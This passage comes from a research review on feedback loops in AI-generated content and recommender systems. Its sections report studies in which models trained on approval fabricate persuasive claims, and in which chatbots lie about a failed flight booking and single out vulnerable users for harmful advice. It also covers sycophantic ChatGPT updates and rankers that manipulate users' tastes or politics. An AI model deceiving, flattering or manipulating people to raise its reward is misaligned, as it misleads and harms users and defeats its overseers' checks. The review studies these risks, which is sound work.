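El and Zou also checked whether real people preferred the trained model's writing. They showed 38 people who had passed attention checks 49 pairs of Llama's sales texts, each with one text from before text-feedback training and one from after. The trained model's text won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% with the simulated audience. This result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies, because the statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent although each person made about 25 of them.

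This check supports the claim that the gains in appeal carry over to people, but it provides little evidence about deception. At the trained model's misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 texts would have contained a misrepresentation, so nearly all of the extra appeal must have come from something else. El and Zou did not run this check for speeches or posts. They acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims, which would weaken the incentive to invent them.

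*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for caution about simulated audiences. The researchers collected 1.17 million answers from Quora, its Chinese counterpart Zhihu, and Reddit, and ranked the answers to each question by votes. Answers with more emotional appeal and more memorable wording tended to rank higher, while explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes. When the researchers asked language models to write for higher engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. A predictor trained on the models' version of an engaging answer did not work on real answers, with correlations between −0.10 and −0.04.

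Zhang and colleagues studied how models write, while El and Zou used a model to choose between texts. But if a model playing a voter has the same preference for evidence, it may reward an invented statistic more than a real voter would. Results may also depend on which models take part. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) reports that some models consistently gain engagement in simulated social networks while others consistently fail to. The share of variation attributed to the choice of model rose from 10.2% with two models in the network to 31.7% with more.

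A small experiment suggests that invented statistics can help persuade people too. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) had 33 people debate GPT-4o mini. In one version, they told the model to tailor its case to the person and allowed it to make up realistic statistics. Participants moved towards the model's side 51% of the time in this version, compared with 32% after reading a fixed argument by a human. Because the debates were also interactive and personalised, the experiment can't show how much the invented statistics contributed.

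### Later tests, with and without harm

The closest thing to a replication in 2026, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues), found a much stronger effect. It used records of 1,221 criminal trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a larger model, the juror, to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check every claim against it.

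The prosecutor's reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. With a stubborn juror who started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller of two main models. Fabricated claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrication increased less with a neutral juror, and it also spread to tasks that weren't part of the training, such as persuading a buyer to view a house.

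Wei and colleagues also asked the models whether their own fabricated claims were true. One such claim, about the 1804 trial of Francis Smith, who killed a man during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, was that nobody had reported a phantom that night. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising claims like this as false, so some of the fabrication was error rather than deliberate deception.

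The reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest persuasion, and logical argument was also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. When the researchers subtracted points for each dishonest or coercive tactic, such tactics fell by more than half, but the prosecutors gained much less persuasive power. Explaining the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the effect wore off during training. The same model played the juror and audited the tactics, so its blind spots may have affected both the reward and the measurement of tactics.

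*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no such harm in a different test, which used customer-service conversations where an agent's employer would prefer to deny a customer something she is owed. The agent first had to show, by answering a neutral question, that it knew what she was owed. None of the business-oriented rewards the researchers tried raised the rate of lying by more than noise, and training for honesty lowered it.

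The two results may be compatible. The customer-service test mainly counts lies about something the model has just shown it knows, whereas the Old Bailey test counts any unsupported claim. Training could greatly increase unsupported claims without changing the number of such lies. The incentives also differ, since an agent can often serve its employer by steering the conversation without saying anything false.

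Appeal can also increase without much loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues developed a procedure that finds over-explained passages in a model's answer and rewrites them. Unlike training on whatever wins, it explicitly requires the rewrite to preserve the answer's facts and position. People preferred the rewritten answers to real answers from the platforms in 67.4% of comparisons, and checks found that the rewrites mostly stayed factually consistent.

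### Learning whom to manipulate

El and Zou's models wrote one text for the whole audience. A generator that has information about the person it is addressing can behave badly with only a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

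The researchers started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users, another model rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the chatbot towards the highly rated ones and away from the poorly rated ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to claim that a flight booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted approval for them.

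Not every user would realistically reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues made only some of them susceptible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earns more thumbs-up than treating everyone alike, because each group gets the answer it rewards.

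Targeting makes average rates hard to interpret. A chatbot that gives harmful advice in 2% of conversations could be making occasional mistakes with anyone, or it could be giving harmful advice to every member of a vulnerable 2%. The targeted chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. A feed's generator would have a user's viewing history instead of a written description, and the experiment doesn't show whether that would be enough for this kind of targeting.

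The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety examples did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, which the filtering model was less likely to catch.

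Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. They argue that their result matters as long as a few real people would reward harmful answers. The simulation does not estimate how many would, or how often a company's other training signals would outweigh their feedback.

### The same drift without training

A model's behaviour can also drift while its weights stay fixed. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) call this in-context reward hacking in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In one of their simulations, a language model wrote tweets to maximise engagement, and in later rounds it could see earlier tweets that had done well. Language models again stood in for the audience. The tweets became more engaging but also more toxic.

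Steering an advertising generator through its prompts creates the same kind of loop, so it could also make the content more toxic. A safety test before deployment would not reveal this drift, because it begins only once results come in.

### A live case: ChatGPT in April 2025

All these experiments used simulated audiences or very small groups of people. The best-documented case from a live product is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

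The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also suspects that changes to the chatbot's memory and to the freshness of its data contributed, so the ratings were probably one cause among several. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

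Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none specifically reported flattery. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it launched the update.

By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

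ChatGPT has no ranker choosing among posts, but it otherwise resembles a closed pipeline, because nobody reads an answer before the user does and users' ratings help train the model. OpenAI investigated itself and published no figures for how much flattery increased or how much of it came from the ratings, so the evidence is limited. The episode does show that approval from real users can mislead a developer in the way the simulations suggest. In its May 2025 account, OpenAI committed to blocking future launches over problems like this one, even when user trials look good.

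## Feedback loops in the data

Companies retrain rankers and generators regularly, and each new version learns mostly from people's responses to what the previous version showed them. The data therefore reflect both people's preferences and the earlier system's choices.

### Only what is shown can be clicked

A ranker that learns from clicks learns nothing about items it doesn't show. Suppose it shows each new video to ten people and drops any video that gets no clicks. A video that one viewer in ten would click has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting none. The ranker then never shows it again, so no later data can correct the underestimate. If the ranker instead overestimates a mediocre video because of a few chance clicks, it shows the video to more people, and their responses soon bring the estimate down to the right level.

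Mass production protects against this kind of bad luck. If a content farm uploads five near-copies of its video, the chance that all five fail is about 0.5%, whereas someone who spent a week making one film gets only one attempt.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated a platform that keeps retraining on such data. Each simulated community had 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived at every step, and each user picked one item based on her rough idea of what she would like and the item's place in the list. The researchers compared four standard recommenders with a random one and with an ideal one built with knowledge of how much each user would benefit from each item. They measured the similarity between two users by dividing the number of items both had consumed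 by the number that at least one of them had consumed.

When the recommenders were trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level seen with the ideal recommender. When they were retrained at every step, all four standard recommenders made choices more alike than the ideal one did, and the gap widened as the cycles continued. Users gained no matching benefit, and those who benefited least were generally those whose choices had become most like those of similar users. Because users' tastes were fixed in the simulation, the feedback loop in the data was enough to produce this result.

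The same loop affects how developers test new rankers. They often use records of past clicks, but Chaney and colleagues point out that such records favour rankers like the one in use when the clicks were made. A better ranker might look worse in the test because it would have shown people things they never had the chance to click.

More accurate predictions may not help either. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulated a user whose interest in an item grew when she clicked on it and shrank when she didn't. Of the five recommenders, those with perfect knowledge of the user narrowed her feed fastest, one that chose at random narrowed it slowest, and two that deliberately tried uncertain items fell in between. Exploration usually slowed the narrowing, but it could also speed it up by helping the system find items she would keep clicking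 on.

The DeepMind researchers found that a steadily growing pool of items can prevent the narrowing, because the system can then limit how often it shows any one item. Generators seem to provide such a pool if each item is a single piece of content. But an item in this model can also be a whole category, and another thousand versions of the same boot advertisement do not add a category.

### When predictions change what they predict

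*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes these loops mathematically. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a ranker predicts that a video will be popular and puts it at the top of the feed, where it gets more clicks partly because of its position.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a piece of data z. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

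PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

In ordinary machine learning the distribution is fixed. Here θ appears twice, so changing the model also changes the data on which it will be judged. Developers seldom know how the data will respond, so they retrain on whatever the current model θₜ has produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is at a stable point if retraining leaves it unchanged, which means no other model would do better on the data this one produces. Its predictions keep coming true, so its developers could easily conclude that it has learned what people want.

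One of the paper's examples, a biased coin, can be recast as a feed. Suppose that 70% of keen walkers and 30% of other people would click on a boot video if the ranker had no influence. The ranker predicts 50% plus θ for walkers and 50% minus θ for everyone else, and its choices move the real click rates in the same direction by a fifth of θ. If it starts with the correct prediction for people it hasn't influenced (θ = 20 points), the real rates become 74% and 26%. Retraining raises θ to 24, which moves the rates again, and the process settles at 25. The ranker's predictions of 75% and 25% are then exactly right, but they describe people under its influence, which has widened the gap between the two groups from 40 points to 50.

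With squared error as the loss, performative risk is lowest at θ = 33, not at the stable point. At θ = 33, the ranker predicts 83% for walkers and the real rate is 77%. That prediction is less accurate than at the stable point, but the loss is lower because individual clicks are easier to predict when rates are further from 50%. A developer who minimised performative risk would therefore push the two groups even further apart. Performative risk measures the model's errors, and includes viewers' interests only if the loss does.

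*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves with a simple example that retraining can even lead to the worst possible outcome. In a feed, the example might work like this. A platform chooses how much exposure e, from 0 to 1, to give long documentaries. Their makers respond to exposure, so the documentaries' quality is 0.75e. The platform gains e × quality from showing them and loses e²/2 because they take up screen space.

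At full exposure, quality is 0.75 and the platform gains 0.25. The platform estimates from its data that cutting exposure to 0.75 would raise the gain to 0.28. But after the cut, the makers put in less effort, quality falls to 0.56, and the gain drops to 0.14. Based on the new data, the platform cuts exposure again, and it keeps doing so until the documentaries have disappeared and the gain is zero. Each decision was correct given the data available at the time. Zero exposure is the only stable point, and it gives the platform the lowest gain of any exposure level it could have chosen.

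Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss has a suitable shape and the data respond weakly enough to the model. Under the same conditions, they show that stable points and optimal ones lie within a certain distance of each other, but Miller and colleagues find that this distance can be too large to be reassuring. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), there can be several stable points. So two platforms with the same audience and software might end up with different feeds because they started with different ones.

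Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, whenever it is used. This is an important limitation for feeds, because the assumption would not hold for an audience that remembers what it saw last year.

### Do rankers favour machine-written text?

Generated items would gain from these loops if rankers gave them even a small initial advantage. The main evidence for such an advantage comes from search. Dense retrievers are models that turn a question and each passage into lists of numbers, then rank the passages by how closely their numbers match the question's. Dai and colleagues reported that these retrievers showed source bias, favouring machine-written passages over human-written ones with the same meaning.

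Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the result in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. They mixed the original passages from two collections with versions that the language model Llama 2 had rewritten while keeping the meaning. All four retrievers they tested favoured the rewrites. On a set of 300 scientific claims, for instance, ANCE ranked the right machine-written passage first for 24.7% of the claims and the right human-written one first for 15.3%.

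They then traced the preference to training. All four retrievers had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions in which annotators marked the relevant passages. Before this training, one of them, Contriever, favoured human text on the scientific claims by 27.7% to 22.7%. Afterwards it favoured machine text by 31.0% to 24.0%. Other retrievers without this training favoured human text on some collections and machine text on others.

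In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale, with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels leaned towards machine text on every dataset, although nine of the 70 differences were not statistically significant. The others gave mixed results. When the researchers took three retrievers that had learned without labels and trained them on MS MARCO, the number of retriever-dataset combinations that leaned towards machine text rose from 16 to 38 out of 42. Some strong leanings became weaker, so the training made the direction more uniform but did not always strengthen the preference.

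Researchers disagree about the cause. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity. Xion and Nejdl tested this by measuring perplexity with the retrievers' own internal representations, and found that it matched relevance about as often as would be expected by chance.

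Huang and colleagues give perplexity a smaller role in explaining why retrievers favour machine-written text. The passages that annotators marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and slightly more specific in their wording than the rest of the collection, and machine-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same ways. A retriever that learns to use fluent, specific wording as a shortcut for judging relevance will therefore favour machine text even if its training data contained none. Across 57.6 million pairs of questions and passages, however, the correlation between perplexity and the retrievers' scores was only about −0.02 to −0.03. If the shortcut explains the bias, it must depend mostly on features that perplexity does not capture.

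The disagreement matters because a bias built into all such models would be hard to remove, while developers can reduce one that comes from training data. Huang and colleagues did so by balancing the examples used in training. But training data can also make the bias worse. When Xion and Nejdl trained retrievers on machine-written versions of the passages, the retrievers developed a pronounced preference for machine text. A ranker that regularly retrains on a feed full of generated items could develop a stronger preference each time.

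All these tests concern search, where passages are judged by whether they answer a person's question. A feed ranker that learns from clicks may pick up other shortcuts, and some could favour human-made content, for instance if viewers linger on faces they know. Xion and Nejdl cite studies that found similar preferences for AI-generated images and videos. *Perplexity Trap* cites others in which language models acting as judges overrated machine-made text, which is relevant to platforms that now use language models to read posts.

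### How a small preference could become a large share

Suppose that 10% of the items on a platform are AI-generated, so the odds of a randomly chosen item being generated are 1 to 9. In each round, ranking multiplies these odds by 1.2. Creators then adjust to what gets seen, so that the next round's supply has the same mix as this round's exposure. After t rounds:

odds = (1/9) × 1.2ᵗ and AI share = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

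Even if nobody on the platform prefers generated items, the AI share reaches 22% after five rounds, 41% after ten and 81% after twenty.

The multiplier of 1.2 is invented, but it is within the range measured in search. In tests by Xion and Nejdl, the four retrievers trained on MS MARCO put the machine-written passage first between 1.07 and 1.7 times as often as the human-written one. The advantage fell to between 1.02 and 1.23 when the researchers scored the first five results. With a multiplier of 1.05, the AI share after ten rounds would be only 15%.

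The assumption that supply follows exposure has an even greater effect. If creators ignored exposure and supply stayed at 10%, the AI share of what people see would be 11.8% in both the first round and the tenth. The bias would be just as strong, but it would not compound. Content farms probably come close to fitting the assumption, but amateurs who post for their friends probably don't.

A check of the ranker alone would miss most of this effect. In the tenth round, AI-generated items make up 36% of the supply and 41% of the exposure, a gap that looks modest even though the AI share has quadrupled. It would also be a mistake to treat a growing AI share as proof of a biased ranker. Generated items are easy to produce, so their share can grow quickly even on a platform whose ranker has no source bias.

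### Generators that learn from generated work

As generated items become more common, they also enter the data used to train new generators. This can cause model collapse, which Pappalardo and colleagues define as the degradation of an AI model over time. Rare subjects are the most likely to disappear. Suppose one in 100 clips in the training data is about bell-ringing. A generator learns this frequency perfectly and makes 100 new clips, on which the company trains the next generator. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 clips is about bell-ringing. If so, the next generator won't learn to make clips about it, and neither will any later one trained the same way.

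This example assumes that each generator learns only from the previous one's output, which is the worst case. The standard reply is that companies can keep the human-made data and add generated data to it, and simple arithmetic shows how much this helps. Suppose that a generator learns the average of some feature, such as how bright its pictures are, from a batch of human-made pictures. Because the batch is finite, the learned average is slightly wrong, with an error variance of v. Each later batch is generated, has the same size and spread, and adds a new chance error. After t batches, including the human one, the error variance is:

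- *Each batch replaces the last:* t × v
- *All batches are kept:* (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) × v, which never exceeds 1.65v

After 100 batches, the typical error is ten times the original if the company throws old data away, but only about 1.3 times if it keeps everything. When it keeps everything, each new batch matters less because it is a smaller share of the total.

The reply is weaker for a closed pipeline, because the generated items that survive there are not a random sample. If the ranker always promotes slightly brighter pictures and the company trains only on those, the errors are all in the same direction and add up. Suppose selection makes each new batch brighter than the current generator's average by an amount d. After 100 batches, the average brightness has shifted by 99d if each batch replaces the last. If the company keeps everything, including the old human data, the average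 has shifted by about 4d and continues to rise slowly.

A steady supply of new human work would do more to limit the shift. If half of each batch is new human work and the other half is generated and selected, the shift levels off at d even if the company discards the old batches. This works only if the people making the new pictures have not started making them brighter so that they rank higher.

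Training on generated data can help models as well as harm them. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, say that large quantities of it can degrade models in some circumstances, but that it was also central to the development of reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. The difference may lie partly in how developers choose the data. They can check a generated solution to a mathematics problem before training on it, but they can't use clicks to check a generated video in the same way.

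### EchoTrace: following errors around the loop

*EchoTrace* used records of film ratings, book purchases and business reviews to test whether information a language model makes up about users spreads through retraining. The researchers built three kinds of recommender. In the first, a language model wrote profiles of the users; in the second, it invented interactions with items nobody had tried yet; and in the third, it made the recommendations itself.

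The study trained each recommender on the earlier part of the records and divided the remaining time into five periods. In each period, the recommender picked as many items for each active user as that user had actually consumed. The simulation then recorded these picks as the user's behaviour and retrained the recommender on them. Users in the main experiment could not reject recommendations, and the study describes this setting as a stress test rather than a realistic one.

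Errors appeared at every stage:

- *Generation.* The model's guesses about 5,400 film viewers were wrong for 93% of occupations, 74% of ages and 25% of genders. It described many of them as film critics, an occupation that does not appear in the data.
- *Selection.* Between 4% and 13% of the directly recommended items did not exist, including a restaurant called "BistroChili's".
- *Retraining.* The recommendations generally became more concentrated on popular items over the five periods. In the film data, one recommender's success at finding items that users really went on to consume fell by up to 6%.

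These results are better evidence that errors persist than that they multiply. The error rate for occupations stayed above 93% throughout, and the share of film viewers that the model took to be male rose only from 85.9% to 86.8%.

The study also found that when the language model made new recommendations from a user's history, the item it gave most attention to was one of its own past recommendations for 86% to 92% of users. The authors suggest that the system may be reinforcing itself. But when half of the new behaviour came from the real records, the figure fell to between 45% and 65%, close to what one would expect if the model mainly attended to recent items regardless of who had chosen them. The higher figures may simply reflect a recent history that contained little besides the model's own recommendations.

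The half-human setting had a larger effect on performance. The recommender that had got worse in the film data improved, with the same measure of success rising 24% over the five periods. The biases and inventions remained, though generally at lower levels. This fits the arithmetic for generators, in which fresh human data limits the drift but doesn't remove it.

*EchoTrace* covers all three stages of the loop, but its language models generate data about users and items, not the articles or videos that people consume. A pipeline that also generated the content would have another place for errors to enter.

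### Evidence from live systems

Most of the evidence for complete loops comes from simulations. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) reports, citing only simulations, that feedback makes popular items more popular and unpopular ones less so. Simulations can isolate a cause because the researcher controls everything else, but the result depends on how the simulated users behave.

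The exposure loop has the most support from live systems. *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (2020) analysed data from a real shopping platform and found that recommendations tended to reinforce users' existing interests. The effect was stronger in clicks than in purchases, perhaps because people think harder before they pay. Generators trained on clicks, as AdLlama was, may therefore learn from the records that the loop distorts most.

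According to the DeepMind researchers, an analysis of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, also found that both the films recommended and the films people engaged with became less varied over time. Neither study establishes how much of this narrowing the recommender caused, since people's interests may narrow without a recommender.

Researchers have observed parts of the other loops. They have measured source bias in working retrieval models, but the test collections held a fixed supply of text, so the tests could not show whether creators respond to the bias. The conditions for model collapse also exist outside the laboratory. Kolt and colleagues cite studies suggesting that generated material makes up a growing share of the internet, and they note that it is still hard to detect and keep out of training data.

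Chaney and colleagues recommend that platforms store information about the recommender in use alongside each record of what people did. Researchers could then begin to separate what people chose from what the system put in front of them.

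## Feedback loops through people's tastes and beliefs

The loops in data can mislead a system even if people's tastes never change. But tastes do change, partly because of what people watch. A system rewarded for engagement can therefore improve its score either by finding what a viewer already likes or by changing her tastes so that she clicks more.

### Why a longer horizon rewards changing people

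Suppose a keen walker clicks on 40% of the walking videos in her feed. She clicks on only 10% of videos about surviving disasters, but after ten of them she is worried enough to click on 60%. Over 100 videos, a ranker that shows only walking gets 40 clicks. A ranker that shows only disasters gets one click from the first ten videos and 54 from the other 90, for a total of 55. Showing only disasters earns the ranker a higher reward only if the reward counts clicks over more than 25 videos.

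Rewarding a ranker only for the next click favors showing a user a video she has a 40% chance of clicking over one she has a 10% chance of clicking. The videos she clicks on most may still change her interests, but the ranker's training does not reward it for changing them.

Michel and Gandon (2024) point out in *Pay Attention* that recommenders find features of content that happen to exploit cognitive biases, without discovering the biases themselves.

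### Short-term rewards as a safeguard

The simple solution of keeping rewards short-term can fail, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve a system's score, and hidden if the system still would not learn that behaviour. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the objective stays the same.

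They tested this with a repeated game in which cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds one point in the next round. A program trained only on its current reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training the programs almost never did. They then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate had collected more points, so they spread, and large populations often learned to cooperate.

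Platforms do something similar when they keep whichever version of a ranker retains users best. Even if each version is trained only to predict the next click, choosing between them this way would favour a version that happens to change people in ways that bring them back.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and where readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Adding the same kind of selection made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted further and the mix of readers changed faster. The extra drift occurred only with recommenders that were more than about 60% accurate. The simulation had drift built in, so it shows that selection can increase such drift but not that real readers would change this way.

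The researchers tried moving each program between copies of its environment, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple game but not on the simulated news site.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied rankers that are openly trained for long-term engagement. Their causal diagram shows that a recommendation can raise later rewards through the record of the user's clicks, as the designers intended, or through the user's opinions, which the system never observes directly. They define a ranker as exploiting user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations could not affect opinions.

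In their simulation, a ranker made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on the others. Each article from the opposing side made her more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to 75%.

The ranker learned a strategy with three phases. It used the first quarter of the recommendations mostly to work out a user's politics. It then showed left-wing users mainly right-wing articles until the halfway point, and left-wing articles after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not try to change centrists' politics, since it could not gain by doing so.

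Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed the polarising effect, though it has some support in research on social media. A crude rule that tried sources at random for ten recommendations and then stuck with the most successful one earned about as much reward as the trained system. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training led to tampering despite this safer alternative. The same result suggests that a platform could give up tampering and lose little reward, at least in this simulation.

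Tampering would also be hard to recognise from the feed alone. A left-wing user who starts seeing many right-wing articles might be in the second phase, but a ranker that predicted she would reply to them angrily could produce the same feed.

### Estimating changes before launch

A developer could reward a ranker for the engagement it would have got from the user's original tastes. But if someone took up politics on her own initiative, the ranker would go on treating her as uninterested. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a method that allows for some change. It has four steps:

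1. *Learn how tastes change.* A model studies past records of what people saw and chose. It estimates each person's tastes at each moment, and training adjusts it until those estimates predict her next choice well.
2. *Simulate the new ranker.* The model predicts what a person would choose from the new ranker's first list, updates her tastes, and repeats this for later lists.
3. *Compare with "safe" tastes.* The method uses two reference points, her tastes at the start and the tastes she would have developed with a random feed. The researchers call the second kind of change natural.
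4. *Penalise the difference.* Training rewards items that she would also have valued with the safe tastes.

If u stands for a person's tastes and x for an item, both written as lists of numbers, the value of the item to her is u · x. The new objective adds three such values:

u_now · x + ν₁ (u_start · x) + ν₂ (u_random · x)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the safe tastes count. In the experiments, all three terms counted equally.

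The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose tastes they could observe directly. Some tastes made users' choices more predictable, which created an incentive for a ranker to shift users towards them. The table shows the total value of the items users chose under each ranker, judged by each set of tastes.

| Ranker | Tastes at the time | Tastes at the start | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
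| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon ranker scored highest when judged by the tastes it had helped create, but users would originally have considered its choices worthless. The short-horizon ranker also changed people's tastes, but less. With the penalty, the long-horizon ranker's choices were worth far more when judged by the safe tastes, partly because it was trained to do well on exactly these measures.

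Engagement falls from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30%, which a platform funded by advertising would probably notice, although Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight. Compared with the ordinary short-horizon ranker, the loss is only about 8%.

A real platform cannot observe tastes, so the researchers also trained a penalised ranker entirely on the learned model's simulated users. It did almost as well. The learned model overestimated the ordinary long-horizon ranker's total across the three measures, at 8.91 when the true total was 6.33, but it still ranked the penalised system higher.

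Generators would make the random feed a less reliable baseline for natural tastes. If most items on a platform are machine-made, a random selection mainly reflects what the generators produce. Tastes formed by such a feed would count as natural even if the generators had been trained on clicks.

### Whose tastes should count

Any such method requires choosing which version of a person to listen to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants to see more. Both versions of Bob would want the system to keep following their current wishes even if those wishes later changed.

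Suppose that the system scores each recommendation by Bob's tastes at that moment. The first conspiracy video scores −100 and each later one +100, so over H recommendations it collects:

−100 + 100 · (H − 1) = 100 · (H − 2)

If leaving Bob alone scores zero, converting him scores higher whenever H is greater than 2. Carroll and colleagues argue that rankers trained for long-term engagement implicitly use this objective, because they count each click when it happens.

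Judging everything by Bob's original tastes would protect him here. But if he already believed in conspiracy theories when he joined, a system using this rule would keep showing them to him and discourage him from changing his mind, a problem the researchers call lock-in.

We can't tell from the scores alone which Bob is right. If the conspiracy videos were replaced with opera, which Bob hates at first and later loves, the same sequence of scores would describe an education. The researchers compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when tastes change. Each one either encouraged influence that people might not want or was so cautious that in many situations the best action was to do nothing.

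People also have preferences about how their tastes change, which may help. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) distinguishes self-development, which people start themselves and generally welcome, from manipulation, which happens without their permission, even if they know how it works. By this standard, a person who asks for an introduction to opera has agreed to the change, while the walker in the first example never agreed to become anxious. A platform would have to ask people how they want their tastes to change, because clicks do not reveal this.

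### What a generator adds

A ranker can move someone's tastes only with items that exist. If the walker would ignore a disaster video but might watch one about hikers caught in a storm, the ranker can show her the storm video only if somebody has made it. A generator can make that video and one for each further step, all fitted to her.

A generator can also try several approaches before the reader sees any of them. *Artificial Influence* (2023) compares this to having a team of speechwriters and delivering whichever speech is predicted to work best. The paper was published when there was little evidence that machines could persuade as well as skilled people.

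*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a language model, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

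The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
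| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did paid research beforehand and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

The models' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

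Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. An audience like this would put little pressure on a generator to be accurate.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

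Most of the change in opinion did not last. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. They also could not detect an effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

### Generated posts and companions in use

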